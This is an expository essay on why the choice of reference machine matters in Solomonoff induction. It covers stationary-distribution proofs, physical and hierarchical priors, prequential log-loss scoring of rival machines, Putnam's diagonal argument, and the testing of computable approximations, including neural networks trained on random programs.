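Müller proved that the set of all universal computers has no stationary distribution. The proof uses a computer M₁ that reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits, and so on. If a block is all zeros, M₁ behaves from then on like an ordinary universal computer U. Otherwise it reads the next block.

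Let M₂ be what M₁ becomes after getting past the first block, M₃ what it becomes after the second, and so on. All of them are universal, because a block of zeros turns any of them into U. They also differ from one another, since each prints a different string when it gets no further input. The probability of getting past block i is 1 − 2^(−i), so the probability of getting past every block is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289

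A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has at least a 28.9% chance of moving along this sequence forever and never returning. By a standard theorem, the long-run probability of being at any particular computer is then zero, so these probabilities can't serve as weights that add up to one. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because it keeps producing slightly modified copies of itself.

A second proof by Müller suggests that a cleverer process would not avoid this problem. The proof applies to any computable rule that reversibly swaps strings for other strings, such as changing every 0 to a 1 and every 1 to a 0. Applying the rule to a computer's output gives another computer. Applying it to the outputs of all universal computers gives the same set of computers, with the same pattern of imitation among them. A stationary distribution would therefore have to give a string and its swapped version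 equal probability. Since such rules can turn any string into infinitely many others, all of these would need the same probability, which could only be zero.

Müller interprets the swaps as renamings. Suppose someone wants to measure the complexity of the state of a box of gas. They could list the particles' positions before their velocities, or the other way round, or use a different number format. Each choice encodes the same state as a different string, and a computable swap converts one encoding into another. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail because of this ambiguity.

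He argues for that conclusion but does not prove it, because his theorems are only about his own process. Part of it holds in general. For any two strings, some renaming swaps them, so a method that treats all renamings alike must give every string the same probability, which is impossible when there are infinitely many strings. But the argument does not apply if there is some reason to prefer one encoding. The remaining proposals all rely on such a reason, which has to come from outside the mathematics.

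### What survives for restricted classes

The walk does have a stationary distribution on some smaller sets of computers. Müller's example fixes a universal computer U and a short string u of at least two bits. The set consists of computers that reset whenever u appears in their input and then behave like U. Random input keeps producing u, so the walk repeatedly resets. If u has two bits, a version of U in the set gets at least 1/4 of the total weight.

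These weights have some attractive properties. They don't depend on where the walk starts. The ratio between the weights of two computers can't exceed 2^k, where k is the number of bits that the more heavily weighted one needs to imitate the other. If the class includes an inverted twin for each computer, which prints 0 for 1 and 1 for 0, then 10111 and 01000 have the same probability, even though any single computer might make one more probable than the other. Under some further conditions, the probability of a string is also exactly the weighted average that Müller set out to find.

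However, someone has to choose the class. In the example, this means choosing u and U, which reintroduces a reference machine, the computer to which all the others reset. Müller also shows that if the walk settles on one class, it settles on every renamed version of that class, so no class can be uniquely natural, at least on these grounds.

### The universe as the reference machine

In *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, Özkural (2015) looks to physics for a reason to choose one reference machine over another. He proposes measuring the complexity of a message by the volume of the smallest physical machine that can emit it. The universe then serves as the reference machine, so nobody has to choose a programming language. A machine M with volume V(M) gets a prior weight proportional to e^(−λV(M)), where λ determines how quickly the weight falls as the volume grows. The probability of a message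 is the total weight of the machines that emit it, divided by the total weight of all machines that emit anything.

He argues that this would remove many of the theory's arbitrary constants, because many of them come from the extra code needed to connect one program to another. He also expects physical size to reflect the real complexity of physical sources, whereas an artificial language might describe them badly and cause large errors on small data sets.

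The proposal still leaves open the units, the value of λ and the physical quantity to measure. Özkural favours Planck units and suggests λ = 1 as the unbiased value, but says that a smaller one may be better for physical reasons. If one machine is 10 units larger than another, it is about 22,000 times less probable with λ = 1 and about 2.7 times less probable with λ = 0.1. He also lists six alternatives to volume, based on the energy or action (energy multiplied by time) needed to run a machine, build it, or both, and these need not rank machines in the same order.

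Renaming is a problem here too. In Özkural's illustration, the machine emits photons and a sensor reads each frequency as a letter. Someone has to choose which letter each frequency stands for, and a different choice would turn the same light into a different message.

People learned the laws of physics from observations, so someone who doesn't yet know what the universe is like can't use it as the reference machine. Choosing a language such as Python because the known laws of physics have short programs in it may be reasonable, but it also uses data.

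Özkural acknowledges that science has no complete description of the universe's lowest level, and that a machine at that level would be hopeless for large-scale problems without added knowledge. He therefore supplies the knowledge separately, in a memory bank that programs can read.

### Solomonoff's defence of subjectivity

According to Özkural, Solomonoff also found an objective machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. He had come to think that subjectivity was desirable and necessary in the method. In his lecture *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, he lists subjectivity as a property of the universal prior, alongside accuracy and incomputability.

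On this view, users build their knowledge into the prior by choosing the machine. An experienced chemist should use a machine on which common chemical patterns have short programs. Looking for a machine with no built-in assumptions would be a mistake, because nobody could use it to solve a hard problem from a realistic amount of data.

Choosing the machine to fit what one already knows is a good answer to the complaint that the choice is arbitrary. An evaluator should then ask whether the person using machine B knows something that supports it. B would be a sensible choice for someone who had watched many similar devices switch to ones after a thousand zeros, and a strange one for anybody else. But this answer requires relevant knowledge, and the universal prior was supposed to determine what to believe without any.

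There is also a risk of counting evidence twice. Suppose some records favour one hypothesis over another by 8 to 1, and a user designs the machine to reflect this. If the user then uses the same records as data, the odds become 64 to 1. Avoiding this requires keeping track of what went into the machine, which is hard when the knowledge is hidden in the lengths of codewords.

### A public machine with private knowledge

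In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make the observer's knowledge explicit by fixing one reference machine, U, and putting everything the observer already has on a separate tape, q, which programs can consult. They call the combination an information vantage point. In their example, U is a command line on a computer and q is a snapshot of its storage and the World Wide Web.

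This resembles the extra input tape that Rathmanner and Hutter suggested for prior knowledge, but the new proposal puts more emphasis on the tape's ability to hold interpreters for other languages. A program that needs Python can give the address of the stored interpreter instead of including a description of Python. According to the paper, nobody needs to worry about having the "wrong" computer, because anyone with access to a more suitable one would already have it on the tape.

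Ebtekar and colleagues also interpret short programs as accessible rather than simple in any absolute sense. A program is accessible if someone at that vantage point would have a fair chance of typing it at random. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is very long, but a reader who knows where to find a copy needs only the words "Text of Hamlet".

Their main theorem compares this predictor with any rival. Let p be the rival's code, including any data built into it. Then for every string x:

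loss using q − loss of the rival ≤ (loss using q − loss using both p and q) + a constant

The part in brackets is the number of bits that the predictor would save on x if it also had the rival's code on its tape. A rival can therefore do much better only if its code contains information about x that isn't in q. For example, a program that includes the results of a thousand future coin flips will beat the universal predictor by about 1,000 bits, but no one is in a position to write it. The paper also proves that short programs can't create such information, even with randomness.

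The theorem holds for any data, and it justifies using the prior better than an appeal to simplicity does. It shows only that no realistic alternative would do much better in total. As Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

The constant still depends on the choice of U. The paper says that U can be chosen to make all such constants small, but small constants do not make a machine neutral. Suppose we modify machine A so that it first reads one extra bit. If that bit is 0, the new machine prints 1,000 zeros and then ones. If it is 1, the machine runs the rest as a program for A. Every old program gets one bit longer, so the new machine's total loss is never more than one bit above A's. But at bit 1,001 of the toy example, the new machine gives another zero a probability of about 3%, while A gives it 99.2%.

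The arrangement of the tape also matters, because programs can refer to some addresses more briefly than others. The paper's example is Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book. Directions to a particular book would be as long as the book itself, unless someone had put it in a special place. So two people with the same knowledge could have different priors if they arranged that knowledge differently.

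An agreed machine is still useful because it prevents people from designing one to suit their conclusions after seeing the data. It also makes many disagreements easier to examine, since two people can compare their tapes and see which items account for the difference.

### How much damage the arbitrary machine does

Defenders of the universal prior sometimes argue that a preference for short programs is unavoidable, and they are partly right. At most 1,000 programs can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, since otherwise the total would exceed one. A similar limit applies at any other threshold, so the probabilities of programs must eventually become tiny as their length increases.

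But this preference is very weak. A prior could make programs more and more probable up to a length of a billion bits, and less probable only after that. One could also shuffle the probabilities among the programs at random, and long programs would still end up with tiny probabilities. The argument therefore doesn't support the usual practice of imagining a language like Python and halving a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit.

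The usual justification for relying on Python-like languages is the invariance theorem, but it is reassuring only if the translation constant is small compared with the data. A person who took in ten megabytes a second for thirty years would receive about 8 × 10^16 bits, far more than the 893-bit constant for Brainfuck. However, no one knows how to estimate the constant for an arbitrary machine, so we can't assume it is smaller than 8 × 10^16 bits. People who rely on Python-like languages seem to be making a stronger assumption, that some things are simpler than others whatever the language. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the invariance theorem.

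The arbitrary choice of reference machine undermines the claim that Solomonoff's method settles which prior is right. The method is still a precise way to work out what follows from a prior chosen on other grounds. Nor does the arbitrary choice make the universal prior worse than its competitors, since every Bayesian has to start from some prior, and an ordinary one may give the true source no weight at all.

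A contrived machine, such as the one with one added instruction, can be very close to a natural one as measured by the lengths of interpreters in both directions. To reject it, people have to judge that the added instruction doesn't belong, which is the judgement about simplicity that the prior was meant to replace. The common reply that only contrived machines cause trouble, and that nobody would use one, still relies on this judgement. The reply is plausible if it means that the languages people actually use can imitate one another with fairly short interpreters, and published interpreters provide some evidence for that.

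Even natural machines could disagree widely about single predictions. Tromp's machine can imitate a Brainfuck machine with an 893-bit interpreter. If the reverse also took 893 bits, the two machines' odds on the next bit could differ by a factor of up to 2^1,786. Their actual predictions may well be much closer, but we can't establish that from the interpreters' lengths.

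## Scoring rival machines on data

A more direct way to compare two machines is to score their predictions against what happens. To keep things simple, suppose that an oracle supplies the exact values of each universal prior. (In practice, people have to score predictors that can actually run.)

### The procedure

The evaluator chooses two machines, U and V, before seeing any data and does not change them afterward. Before each bit arrives, the evaluator records the probabilities that each machine's prior gives for it. After the bit arrives, the evaluator adds each machine's log loss to that machine's total. The machine with the smaller total has predicted better so far.

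Suppose U gives the first three outcomes probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8, while V gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. U loses 0.32 + 1 + 0.32 = 1.64 bits and V loses 1.32 + 1 + 0.32 = 2.64 bits, so U leads by one bit.

Each machine predicts every bit exactly once, using only earlier bits. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* contrasts this with cross-validation, which repeatedly hides part of the data and predicts it from the rest, so later observations can help predict earlier ones. The abstract of the tutorial *Prequential Analysis* explains that two observations can then each contribute to the other's forecast, which makes a method look better than it is.

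### Judging only the forecasts issued

Statisticians call this kind of assessment prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". The approach goes back to Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). *Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) states its main rule, the weak prequential principle, under which any measure of a forecaster's success should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed. The forecaster need not have a method, and could simply announce a chance of rain each day.

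Some natural-looking measures break this rule. Suppose a forecaster gives the first bit a 50% chance of being a one, sees a zero, and then gives the second bit a 30% chance of being a one. The chance of a one on the second bit, as judged at the outset, also depends on what the forecaster would have said if the first bit had been a one. If the forecaster would still have said 30%, that initial chance is 30%. If the forecaster would have said 90%, it is 60%. The two cases have identical records, so a measure that treats them differently depends on a forecast that nobody issued.

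The principle suits universal priors because an evaluator can't check everything they contain. There are 2^1,000 possible strings of 1,000 bits, but scoring a prior on one of them takes only 1,000 forecasts, one for each bit.

In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls the rule "a rather vague principle" and adds that it is unavoidable in some settings, where there is nothing to examine except forecasts and outcomes. An evaluator of universal priors is mostly in that position. If the evaluator did know how a machine worked, the principle would exclude useful information. For example, machines A and B issue identical forecasts for a thousand zeros, so any measure that obeys the principle must rate them equally at that point, even if the evaluator knows from B's instructions that the switch is coming.

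Many measures satisfy the principle, but some are weak. Calibration, for example, requires the average forecast to match the long-run proportion of ones, so a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated on a sequence that alternates between one and zero. Dawid and Vovk describe a stricter version that also checks subsequences chosen in advance, such as every second bit, and this forecaster would fail it. Log loss reveals the weakness without these extra checks. The forecaster loses one bit on every prediction, while a machine that has learned the alternation loses almost nothing.

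### Log loss and the Bayes factor

Log loss also fits directly into Bayes' rule. The Bayes factor between two hypotheses is the probability that one gives to the data divided by the probability that the other gives. Since a prior's total loss on a string x is −log₂ M(x), subtracting one total from the other gives:

total loss of V − total loss of U = log₂ (M_U(x) / M_V(x))

The right-hand side is the logarithm of the Bayes factor for U over V. In the three-bit example, U gives the data a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 and V gives them 0.16. The Bayes factor is 2, and its logarithm is the one-bit lead. The evaluator multiplies the prior odds between the machines by the Bayes factor to get the new odds, so every bit of lead doubles the odds.

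The odds between machines U and V determine how much each machine's forecast should count when the evaluator combines the two. Taken literally, the odds compare the hypothesis that the data came from U fed with coin flips with the same hypothesis about V. Someone who thinks the data come from a particular computable source needn't believe either hypothesis, but can still use the odds as weights.

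### A source with a shorter description on one machine

Suppose the true source generates a fixed sequence with a 30-bit description on U and a 50-bit description on V. The evaluator starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against U. To show how the losses build up, we give each prior only one other hypothesis, a fair coin, which gets all the remaining weight.

| Bits seen | Total loss of U | Total loss of V | Bayes factor for U | Odds, U to V |
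|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | about 1 | 1 to 999 |
| 30 | 29 | 30 | 2 | 1 to 500 |
| 40 | 30 | 40 | 1,024 | 1.02 to 1 |
| 50 | 30 | 49 | 524,288 | 524 to 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 50 | 1,048,576 | 1,049 to 1 |

For the first 20 bits, both priors put nearly all their weight on the fair coin and have a log loss of about one bit per prediction. Each bit of data halves the fair coin's weight relative to the true source. The two hypotheses reach equal weight after about 30 bits under U and about 50 under V. Almost all of U's lead comes from the twenty or so predictions in between. For example, U gives the correct value of bit 41 a probability of 99.95%, while V gives it 50.05%.

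After that, both machines predict almost perfectly and the lead stays at 20 bits. The Bayes factor is then about 2^20, which turns odds of 1,000 to 1 against U into odds of about 1,049 to 1 in its favour.

In a real universal prior, longer programs for the same sequence also add weight. If V had 1,024 further programs of 60 bits each, they would add as much weight as another 50-bit program and reduce U's lead to 19 bits. The difference in length between the shortest programs is therefore only a guide to the final lead.

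Whenever the true source is computable, the Bayes factor between two universal priors levels off in this way with probability one. By contrast, when comparing two simple hypotheses, such as two coins with different biases, evidence for the true one usually keeps growing. If the initial odds against U had been 10 million to 1, they would have fallen to about 9.5 to 1 and stayed there. More data would not help, because the two machines' forecasts would by then be practically the same.

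The evidence can also come late. In the two-hypothesis example with A and B, the Bayes factor stays at exactly 1 through the first thousand zeros, then jumps to 128 in favour of A if bit 1,001 is also a zero.

### A bet against the other machine

Evaluators who don't want to put prior odds on machines can use Dawid and Vovk's interpretation of the score as a gambler's capital. The gambler starts with £1 and bets on each bit at odds that are fair under V's forecasts. If the gambler divides the money between zero and one in proportion to U's forecast probabilities, the capital after the data x is M_U(x)/M_V(x) pounds. This is the Bayes factor, so in the worked example £1 grows to more than £1 million.

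If V's forecasts were the true probabilities, then by a standard theorem the chance that the gambler's capital ever reaches 2^k pounds would be at most 2^(−k), whatever strategy the gambler used. A 20-bit lead is therefore strong evidence against V's forecasts, even without prior odds. It is not equally strong evidence for U, since some other machine might beat both.

This guarantee holds no matter when the evaluator stops, which is useful when nobody has decided how much data to collect. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) builds a statistical test from a similar ratio of two forecasting systems. According to the paper, agreement with the prequential principle isn't enough to justify a test. The machine that supplies the bets also has to predict well, or the gambler will win nothing even when V is badly wrong.

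### A hyperprior over every machine

The evaluator doesn't have to stop at two machines. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, a preprint from August, describes a predictor that gives some weight to every universal machine. The weights form a hyperprior, H, and the predictor's probability for a string x is

M_H(x) = Σᵢ H(Uᵢ) · Mᵢ(x)

where Mᵢ is the universal prior of machine Uᵢ. With only the two machines from the worked example, the weights would be 1/1,001 for U and 1,000/1,001 for V. The combined predictor's total loss would approach 39.97 bits, about ten more than U's and ten fewer than V's.

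Young is mainly interested in learning from a dataset of separate sequences, such as a collection of documents, and he presents the method as an ideal version of what language models do in training. Joining the sequences into one long string would allow ordinary Solomonoff induction, but it would also put them in an order. If someone had sorted the documents, the predictor might learn the sorting rule instead of what documents are like.

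Young therefore starts from a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose that in an endless series of items, every ordering is equally probable. Then the series behaves as though someone had picked a probability distribution at random and drawn each item from it independently. In Young's method, the hyperprior describes uncertainty about that distribution. (Young assumes that the theorem carries over to distributions that a computer can only approximate from below. He expects a proof but doesn't have one.)

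After a dataset X of sequences x₁, …, xₙ, the weight of each machine becomes

H(Uᵢ | X) = H(Uᵢ) · Mᵢ(x₁) · Mᵢ(x₂) · … · Mᵢ(xₙ)

This is Bayes' rule without the final rescaling. Young leaves out the rescaling because a computer could not approximate the rescaled weights from below. The predictions for the next bit are the same either way.

Each machine starts afresh on each sequence, so a lead no longer levels off. If the true source produced the same long sequence every time, U would gain 20 bits on each copy. It would be 100 bits ahead after five copies, and enough copies would outweigh any finite prior odds against it.

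The error bound comes from dominance, as it did for single sequences. If the true source μ has weight H(μ) in the hyperprior, then

total loss on X − total loss of μ on X ≤ −log₂ H(μ)

If the true source has a weight of 2^(−40), the predictor loses at most 40 bits more than the source over the whole dataset. Over 1,000 sequences, that is at most 0.04 bits per sequence on average.

This bound requires the hyperprior to give weight to the source itself. Many sources, such as a fair coin, are not universal machines, so a hyperprior over universal machines leaves them out. In a footnote, Young suggests multiplying some universal machine's weight by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the source's codeword on that machine. This seems to be a mistake, because it counts the codeword once, while a machine that starts afresh on each sequence needs it every time. With a 10-bit codeword and 1,000 sequences,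 the extra loss is guaranteed to be at most 10,000 bits, not 10. The bound does hold if the hyperprior gives weight to all machines, universal or not.

### Mixtures of universal priors are universal priors

The attempt to average over machines failed because a mixture of universal priors is itself a universal prior. Young also proves the converse, that every universal prior is a mixture of all the universal priors, with positive weight on each.

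The proof is short. Let ξ be any universal prior, and let c be any mixture that gives positive weight to every universal prior. Since ξ includes every hypothesis that a computer can approximate from below, it includes c. Take away a small part δ of the weight that ξ gives to c, then scale up what remains so that the total is unchanged. The result, ξ′, is still a universal prior, and

ξ = (1 − δ) · ξ′ + δ · c

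Both terms on the right are made of universal priors, and c includes all of them, so ξ is a mixture of the required kind. If δ is 0.01, at least 99% of the weight is on ξ′, and c spreads 1% over all the universal priors. The proof shows that such a mixture exists but doesn't always give a way to find it.

For any single sequence, then, ordinary Solomonoff induction can make any prediction that Young's method can. This remains true after the hyperprior is trained on a dataset, because its predictions for the next sequence are still those of some universal machine. Young describes training as the predictor updating its own reference machine.

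The data and the hyperprior together determine the machine, so the free choice is now the hyperprior rather than the machine. Young says that his method depends on its hyperprior just as Solomonoff induction depends on its machine. Suppose the dataset consists of many sequences of exactly 1,000 zeros, and the only candidates are A and B. Both machines give each sequence the same probability, so the odds between them never change, however many such sequences are added. If the hyperprior favours A by 9 to 1, the predicted chance that a longer sequence has a zero at bit 1,001 is about 89%, but if it favours B by 9 to 1, the chance is about 11%.

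Choosing a hyperprior, unlike choosing a single machine, means deciding how fast to learn from one sequence to the next as well as what to predict at the start. Suppose a sequence can only be all zeros or all ones. One hyperprior divides its weight equally between a machine that gives zeros a probability of 90% and a machine that gives ones a probability of 90%. Another puts nearly all its weight on a machine that gives each a probability of 50%. Both hyperpriors give zeros a probability of 50% for the first sequence. If that sequence is all zeros, the divided hyperprior raises the probability to 82% for the next one, while the concentrated hyperprior stays at about 50%.

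A further prior over hyperpriors could be updated on data, but its weights would also have to be chosen. For a single sequence, the extra level would again produce an ordinary universal prior. Müller's random walk would have ended this regress if it had converged to a fixed set of weights.

### Universality is undecidable

A practical obstacle to a hyperprior over all universal machines is that universality is undecidable, so no program can correctly determine for every machine whether it is universal. A computer can list machines that can be proved universal, but Young notes that it can never list the whole class this way.

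His theorem makes this harmless, at least for the set of available priors. The proof works for any list that contains all the universal machines, whatever else is on it. An evaluator can therefore list every Turing machine, which is easy, and give each one a positive weight. Some won't be universal. A machine that prints only zeros, for example, loses all its weight as soon as a one appears in the data. The universal machines always keep some weight, because they give every string a positive probability. A list of all machines yields the same set of priors as a list of only the universal ones.

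The extra machines affect particular predictions. If the machine that prints only zeros has a hyperprior weight of 1/2, another zero starts out more probable than it would without that machine. An evaluator who wants to avoid this can reduce the weight, and has to choose the weights anyway.

A few rivals remain outside the set. Wood and colleagues constructed a prior that gives exactly 1/2 to each value of the first bit and then continues like a universal prior. It has the dominance property, but no universal machine produces it, because every such machine loses some probability to programs that print nothing. Young shows that no hyperprior produces it either. Prequential scoring can still compare it with the others, since the score uses only its forecasts.

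### A machine built after the data

The easiest way to cheat is to look at the data first and build them into the machine. Müller's rigged computer, R, has a string of a million random bits built in and otherwise behaves like the natural computer N. On that string, R loses less than one bit and N loses about a million. The Bayes factor in favour of R is therefore about 2^1,000,000, which no reasonable prior odds could outweigh.

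R's score is no evidence that it will predict future bits well, because the designer could have attached any prediction to the end of the record. Suppose the designer makes R's built-in string continue with zeros forever. R will then forecast zeros with near certainty, because the string has matched every bit so far. If the next bit is a one, R loses about a million bits at once, which erases its lead, and from then on it predicts just as N does.

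The weak prequential principle doesn't by itself catch a machine chosen after the data were seen. Under the principle, the evaluator ignores how the forecasts were made, and a list of forecasts and outcomes looks the same whether someone fixed the machine before the data or after. Requiring each forecast to be issued before its outcome protects against this. In the betting version, the gambler has to place each bet before the bit arrives. An evaluator can still admit a machine proposed late, but should score it only on data that arrive after the proposal.

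Hutter argues that the universal prior has a built-in defence against theories fitted to old evidence. His example is general relativity, which explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. If the theory has a short program, it has a high prior weight, even though astronomers knew about the oddity before Einstein published. A hypothesis made by copying in the evidence needs a program at least roughly as long as the shortest description of that evidence, so it is "automatically penalized". This works well as long as the machine stays the same. But on R, the million-bit record has a one-bit program, so a hypothesis that copies it gets almost no penalty.

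Cheating can also be gradual and unintentional. Someone might try a thousand machines on the same data and report only the best. If all of them were fixed in advance, the evaluator can correct for this. When V's forecasts are the true probabilities, the chance that any of the thousand ever gets 20 bits ahead is at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%. With a million rivals the limit is about 95%, so a 20-bit lead is no longer strong evidence against V. The evaluator can't make this correction when someone keeps adjusting a machine until it fits and nobody knows how many versions were possible.

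### Charging for the machine's description

Another remedy is to add the length of each machine's description to its total loss. A record hidden in the machine then lengthens the description by as much as it reduces the loss. But the length depends on which machine reads the description. The table gives approximate totals for N and R on the million-bit string, both when N reads the descriptions and when R does.

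| Machine that reads the descriptions | Total for N, in bits | Total for R, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| N | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| R | 1,000,001 | 1 |

When N reads the descriptions, R's description takes about a million bits, which cancels R's advantage and leaves the two machines tied. When R reads them, R's description takes no bits and N's takes one, so R wins by about the same margin as it did without a penalty for description length.

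Penalizing a machine by ℓ bits has the same effect on the comparison as giving it a hyperprior weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ). So this remedy is a hyperprior whose weights come from another reference machine. Someone could ask for a description of that machine too, but measuring the description's length would require yet another machine.

The regress matters less when the leads are large. Suppose two machines can each imitate the other with 893 extra bits, the length of Tromp's interpreter for Brainfuck. If the evaluator switches from one to the other to measure descriptions, the difference between any two competitors' description lengths changes by at most 1,786 bits. With either machine, the evaluator would therefore detect a million-bit record of random data hidden in a competitor. But a 20-bit lead like the one in the worked example could disappear or reverse, so the evaluator has to choose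 both the measuring machine and the competitors before seeing the data.

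## Testing computable approximations in place of the prior

No oracle for the universal prior exists, so every recorded score comes from a computable predictor. An evaluator can test a computable approximation, but then has to work out how much the result applies to the prior itself.

### What people run instead

The usual way to get a runnable version is to limit everything in the definition that could go on forever. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, limit programs to L bits, running time to s steps and output to n symbols. For strings x of up to n symbols, this gives:

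M_{s,L,n}(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over programs p of at most L bits whose output begins with x within s steps

A computer can exactly calculate an approximation to M(x) that limits program length and running time, because only finitely many programs are short enough and each one runs for a limited time. Raising the limits brings the approximation closer to M(x).

A small change in the limits can have a very large effect. Suppose we add "fair coin" to the example of machines A and B, with an 8-bit codeword on both. We then approximate each prior by keeping only the hypotheses with codewords of up to 10 bits. A's approximation contains "zeros forever" and "fair coin". B's contains "1,000 zeros, then ones" and "fair coin", but leaves out "zeros forever" because it takes 12 bits on B.

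Suppose the data are zeros forever. At bit 1,001, B's approximation gives a zero a probability of about 2^(−1,004). The only remaining hypothesis that allows a zero is the fair coin, whose weight relative to the switch has halved with each of the previous thousand zeros. The approximation therefore loses about 1,004 bits on this prediction, while the full prior in the example loses about 7. After that, the approximation has only the fair coin left, so it gives every later zero a probability of 50%, whereas the full prior would recover immediately.

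Sterkenburg points out that a forecaster who keeps improving the estimate without fixed limits still has to stop at some point and issue a forecast. If a program can decide when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and can't have the universal prior's guarantee. If no program can decide, it is misleading to say that computation makes the prior attainable.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Computable procedures can't have the guarantee because of Putnam's 1963 argument against Carnap. Putnam proposed that a formal method of inductive inference should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable. He proved that no method can satisfy both conditions.

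Let p be any computable predictor. The proof builds a sequence as follows:

1. Calculate the probability that p gives to a one as the next bit.
2. If this probability is below 1/2, make the next bit a one. Otherwise, make it a zero.
3. Show p the new bit and go back to step 1.

The resulting sequence is computable, because a program can run p and apply the rule. But p never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so its forecasts never converge to the truth. After n bits it has lost at least n bits in total, which is no better than ignoring the data and always answering "50%". (If a program can only estimate p's probabilities, it may be unable to recognise an exact tie. It can still always find a bit with a probability of at most 0.51, which is enough for the argument.)

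The sequence can be simple. As Neth notes, the sequence built against a predictor that always assigns 50% is all zeros. Against Laplace's rule, the construction produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The rule gives the first four of these bits probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. Its predictions never reflect the alternation because they depend only on the counts of ones and zeros.

An exact universal prior would learn any of these sequences. If the program for p and the extra instructions together take 5,000 bits, the prior's total loss is at most 5,000 bits, while p's loss over the first million bits of the sequence is at least a million bits. Nobody can use the same construction against the exact prior, because step 1 would require calculating its forecasts.

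Sterkenburg uses a similar construction to prove that a computer can't even approximate those forecasts from below. If it could, a program could print ones until the rising estimate for another one passed 50%, then print a single zero, and repeat this forever. Each run of ones would end, because the prior's probability for another one approaches 100% on any sequence that is all ones from some point on. The whole sequence would be computable, so the prior's probability for the correct next digit should approach 100% on it too. But the prior would give each of the infinitely many zeros a probability below 50%, which is a contradiction.

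Putnam's argument rules out a computable predictor that works on every computable sequence, but it gives little reason to expect computable predictors to do badly on ordinary data. If the predictor is a neural network with a billion 16-bit weights, the obvious program for the sequence built to defeat it contains the whole network, so the program is about 16 billion bits long. Unless a much shorter program exists, the exact prior isn't guaranteed to beat constant 50% forecasts on that sequence until it has seen about 16 billion bits. The sequence is also strange, since producing each bit requires running the network.

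### What a small average error can hide

An approximation can do very well on average and still fail badly on a particular source. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measure an approximation's quality by η, its expected extra log loss relative to the ideal predictor when the data come from the ideal mixture. This is an average over sources, weighted by the prior.

Averaged over sources in this way, the extra squared error is at most a constant multiple of η. But for a particular source with prior weight w, it can be as large as a constant multiple of η/w, so each extra bit in the source's codeword doubles the possible error.

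The proof puts the approximation's errors after a string that the ideal mixture rarely produces. Suppose the mixture gives a string y probability 2^(−20), nearly all of it from one deterministic source. We replace the next 10,485 predictions along that source's sequence after y with 50% and leave all the others unchanged. Only about one in a million sequences drawn from the mixture begins with y, so the expected extra loss is at most 10,485 × 2^(−20), or just under 0.01 bits. But if the data come from that source, y is certain to appear, and the approximation is then off by 0.5 on 10,485 predictions in a row. Its total squared error is at least 2,621, while Solomonoff's bound for the exact mixture is about 7.

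An evaluator who drew 6,000 test sequences from the ideal mixture would have only about a 0.6% chance of seeing y. An approximation could therefore score well on average in such a test and still fail seriously on a source that matters.

Li and Teng also consider test data drawn from a different prior. If the new prior gives no source more than C times its old weight, the total squared error is at most of the order of log C + Cη. When the new prior belongs to another universal machine, C can be about 2^c, where c is the number of extra bits the original machine needs to imitate the new one. With η at 0.01 and c at 7, log C + Cη is about 8. With c at 893, Cη is enormous unless η is below about 2^(−893). This is only an upper limit, and the approximation may do much better, but the theorem gives no general reason to expect success on one machine's output to carry over to another's.

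### Counting what small machines print

Hector Zenil, Fernando Soler-Toscano and colleagues estimate the probabilities of short strings by running every Turing machine of a given small size on a blank tape and counting the outputs. The more machines print a string and halt, the higher its estimated probability.

In a standard version, a machine has n states and two symbols. Its table has 2n entries, one instruction for each combination of state and symbol. Each instruction either writes a symbol and halts, or writes a symbol, moves one step left or right, and enters one of the n states. There are therefore 4n + 2 possible instructions per entry and (4n + 2)^(2n) possible machines.

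With one state there are 36 machines. Twelve halt immediately, six printing 0 and six printing 1. The other 24 move along the blank tape forever. With five states there are about 26.6 trillion machines, so this method is practical only for very small machines.

Anyone who counts all machines instead of choosing one reference machine still has to decide how to write the tables, how many symbols to allow and what counts as output, and then gives every table equal weight. These decisions play the same role as the choice of codewords in a universal prior. One can check how much they matter by repeating the count with other models of computation, such as cellular automata (rows or grids of cells that update by a fixed local rule), and comparing the rankings of strings.

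Close agreement between the rankings would be evidence that these models treat short strings similarly. It wouldn't show that they make similar predictions, because a ranking leaves out how much more probable one string is than another. Suppose two models both rank 0000 above 0001, the first by a ratio of 2 to 1 and the second by 200 to 1. After 000, the first model assigns another zero a probability of about 67%, and the second assigns it 99.5%.

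Agreement between a few familiar models also can't establish anything about all universal machines. Ebtekar and colleagues note that universal priors can distribute probability arbitrarily over the strings of any given length, so some universal machine reverses any ranking that the familiar models share. Comparing the familiar models could still help someone who already thinks they are the reasonable ones, by showing whether the choice among them matters much for short strings.

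### Neural networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues instead trained neural networks to predict the output of random programs. If training sequences come from a mixture of sources, the Bayesian mixture with the same weights gives the forecasts with the lowest expected log loss. So a sufficiently flexible network, trained perfectly on the output of a universal machine fed with random bits, would reproduce that machine's universal prior. Real training is finite and imperfect, so experiments were needed to establish how well this works in practice.

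The machine was BrainPhoque, a variant of Brainfuck with seven instructions and, in the main tests, 17 output symbols. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed up to 256 symbols. The researchers tested five kinds of network in three sizes and trained each version from three random starting points on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences. The networks included transformers, which most large language models use, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory.

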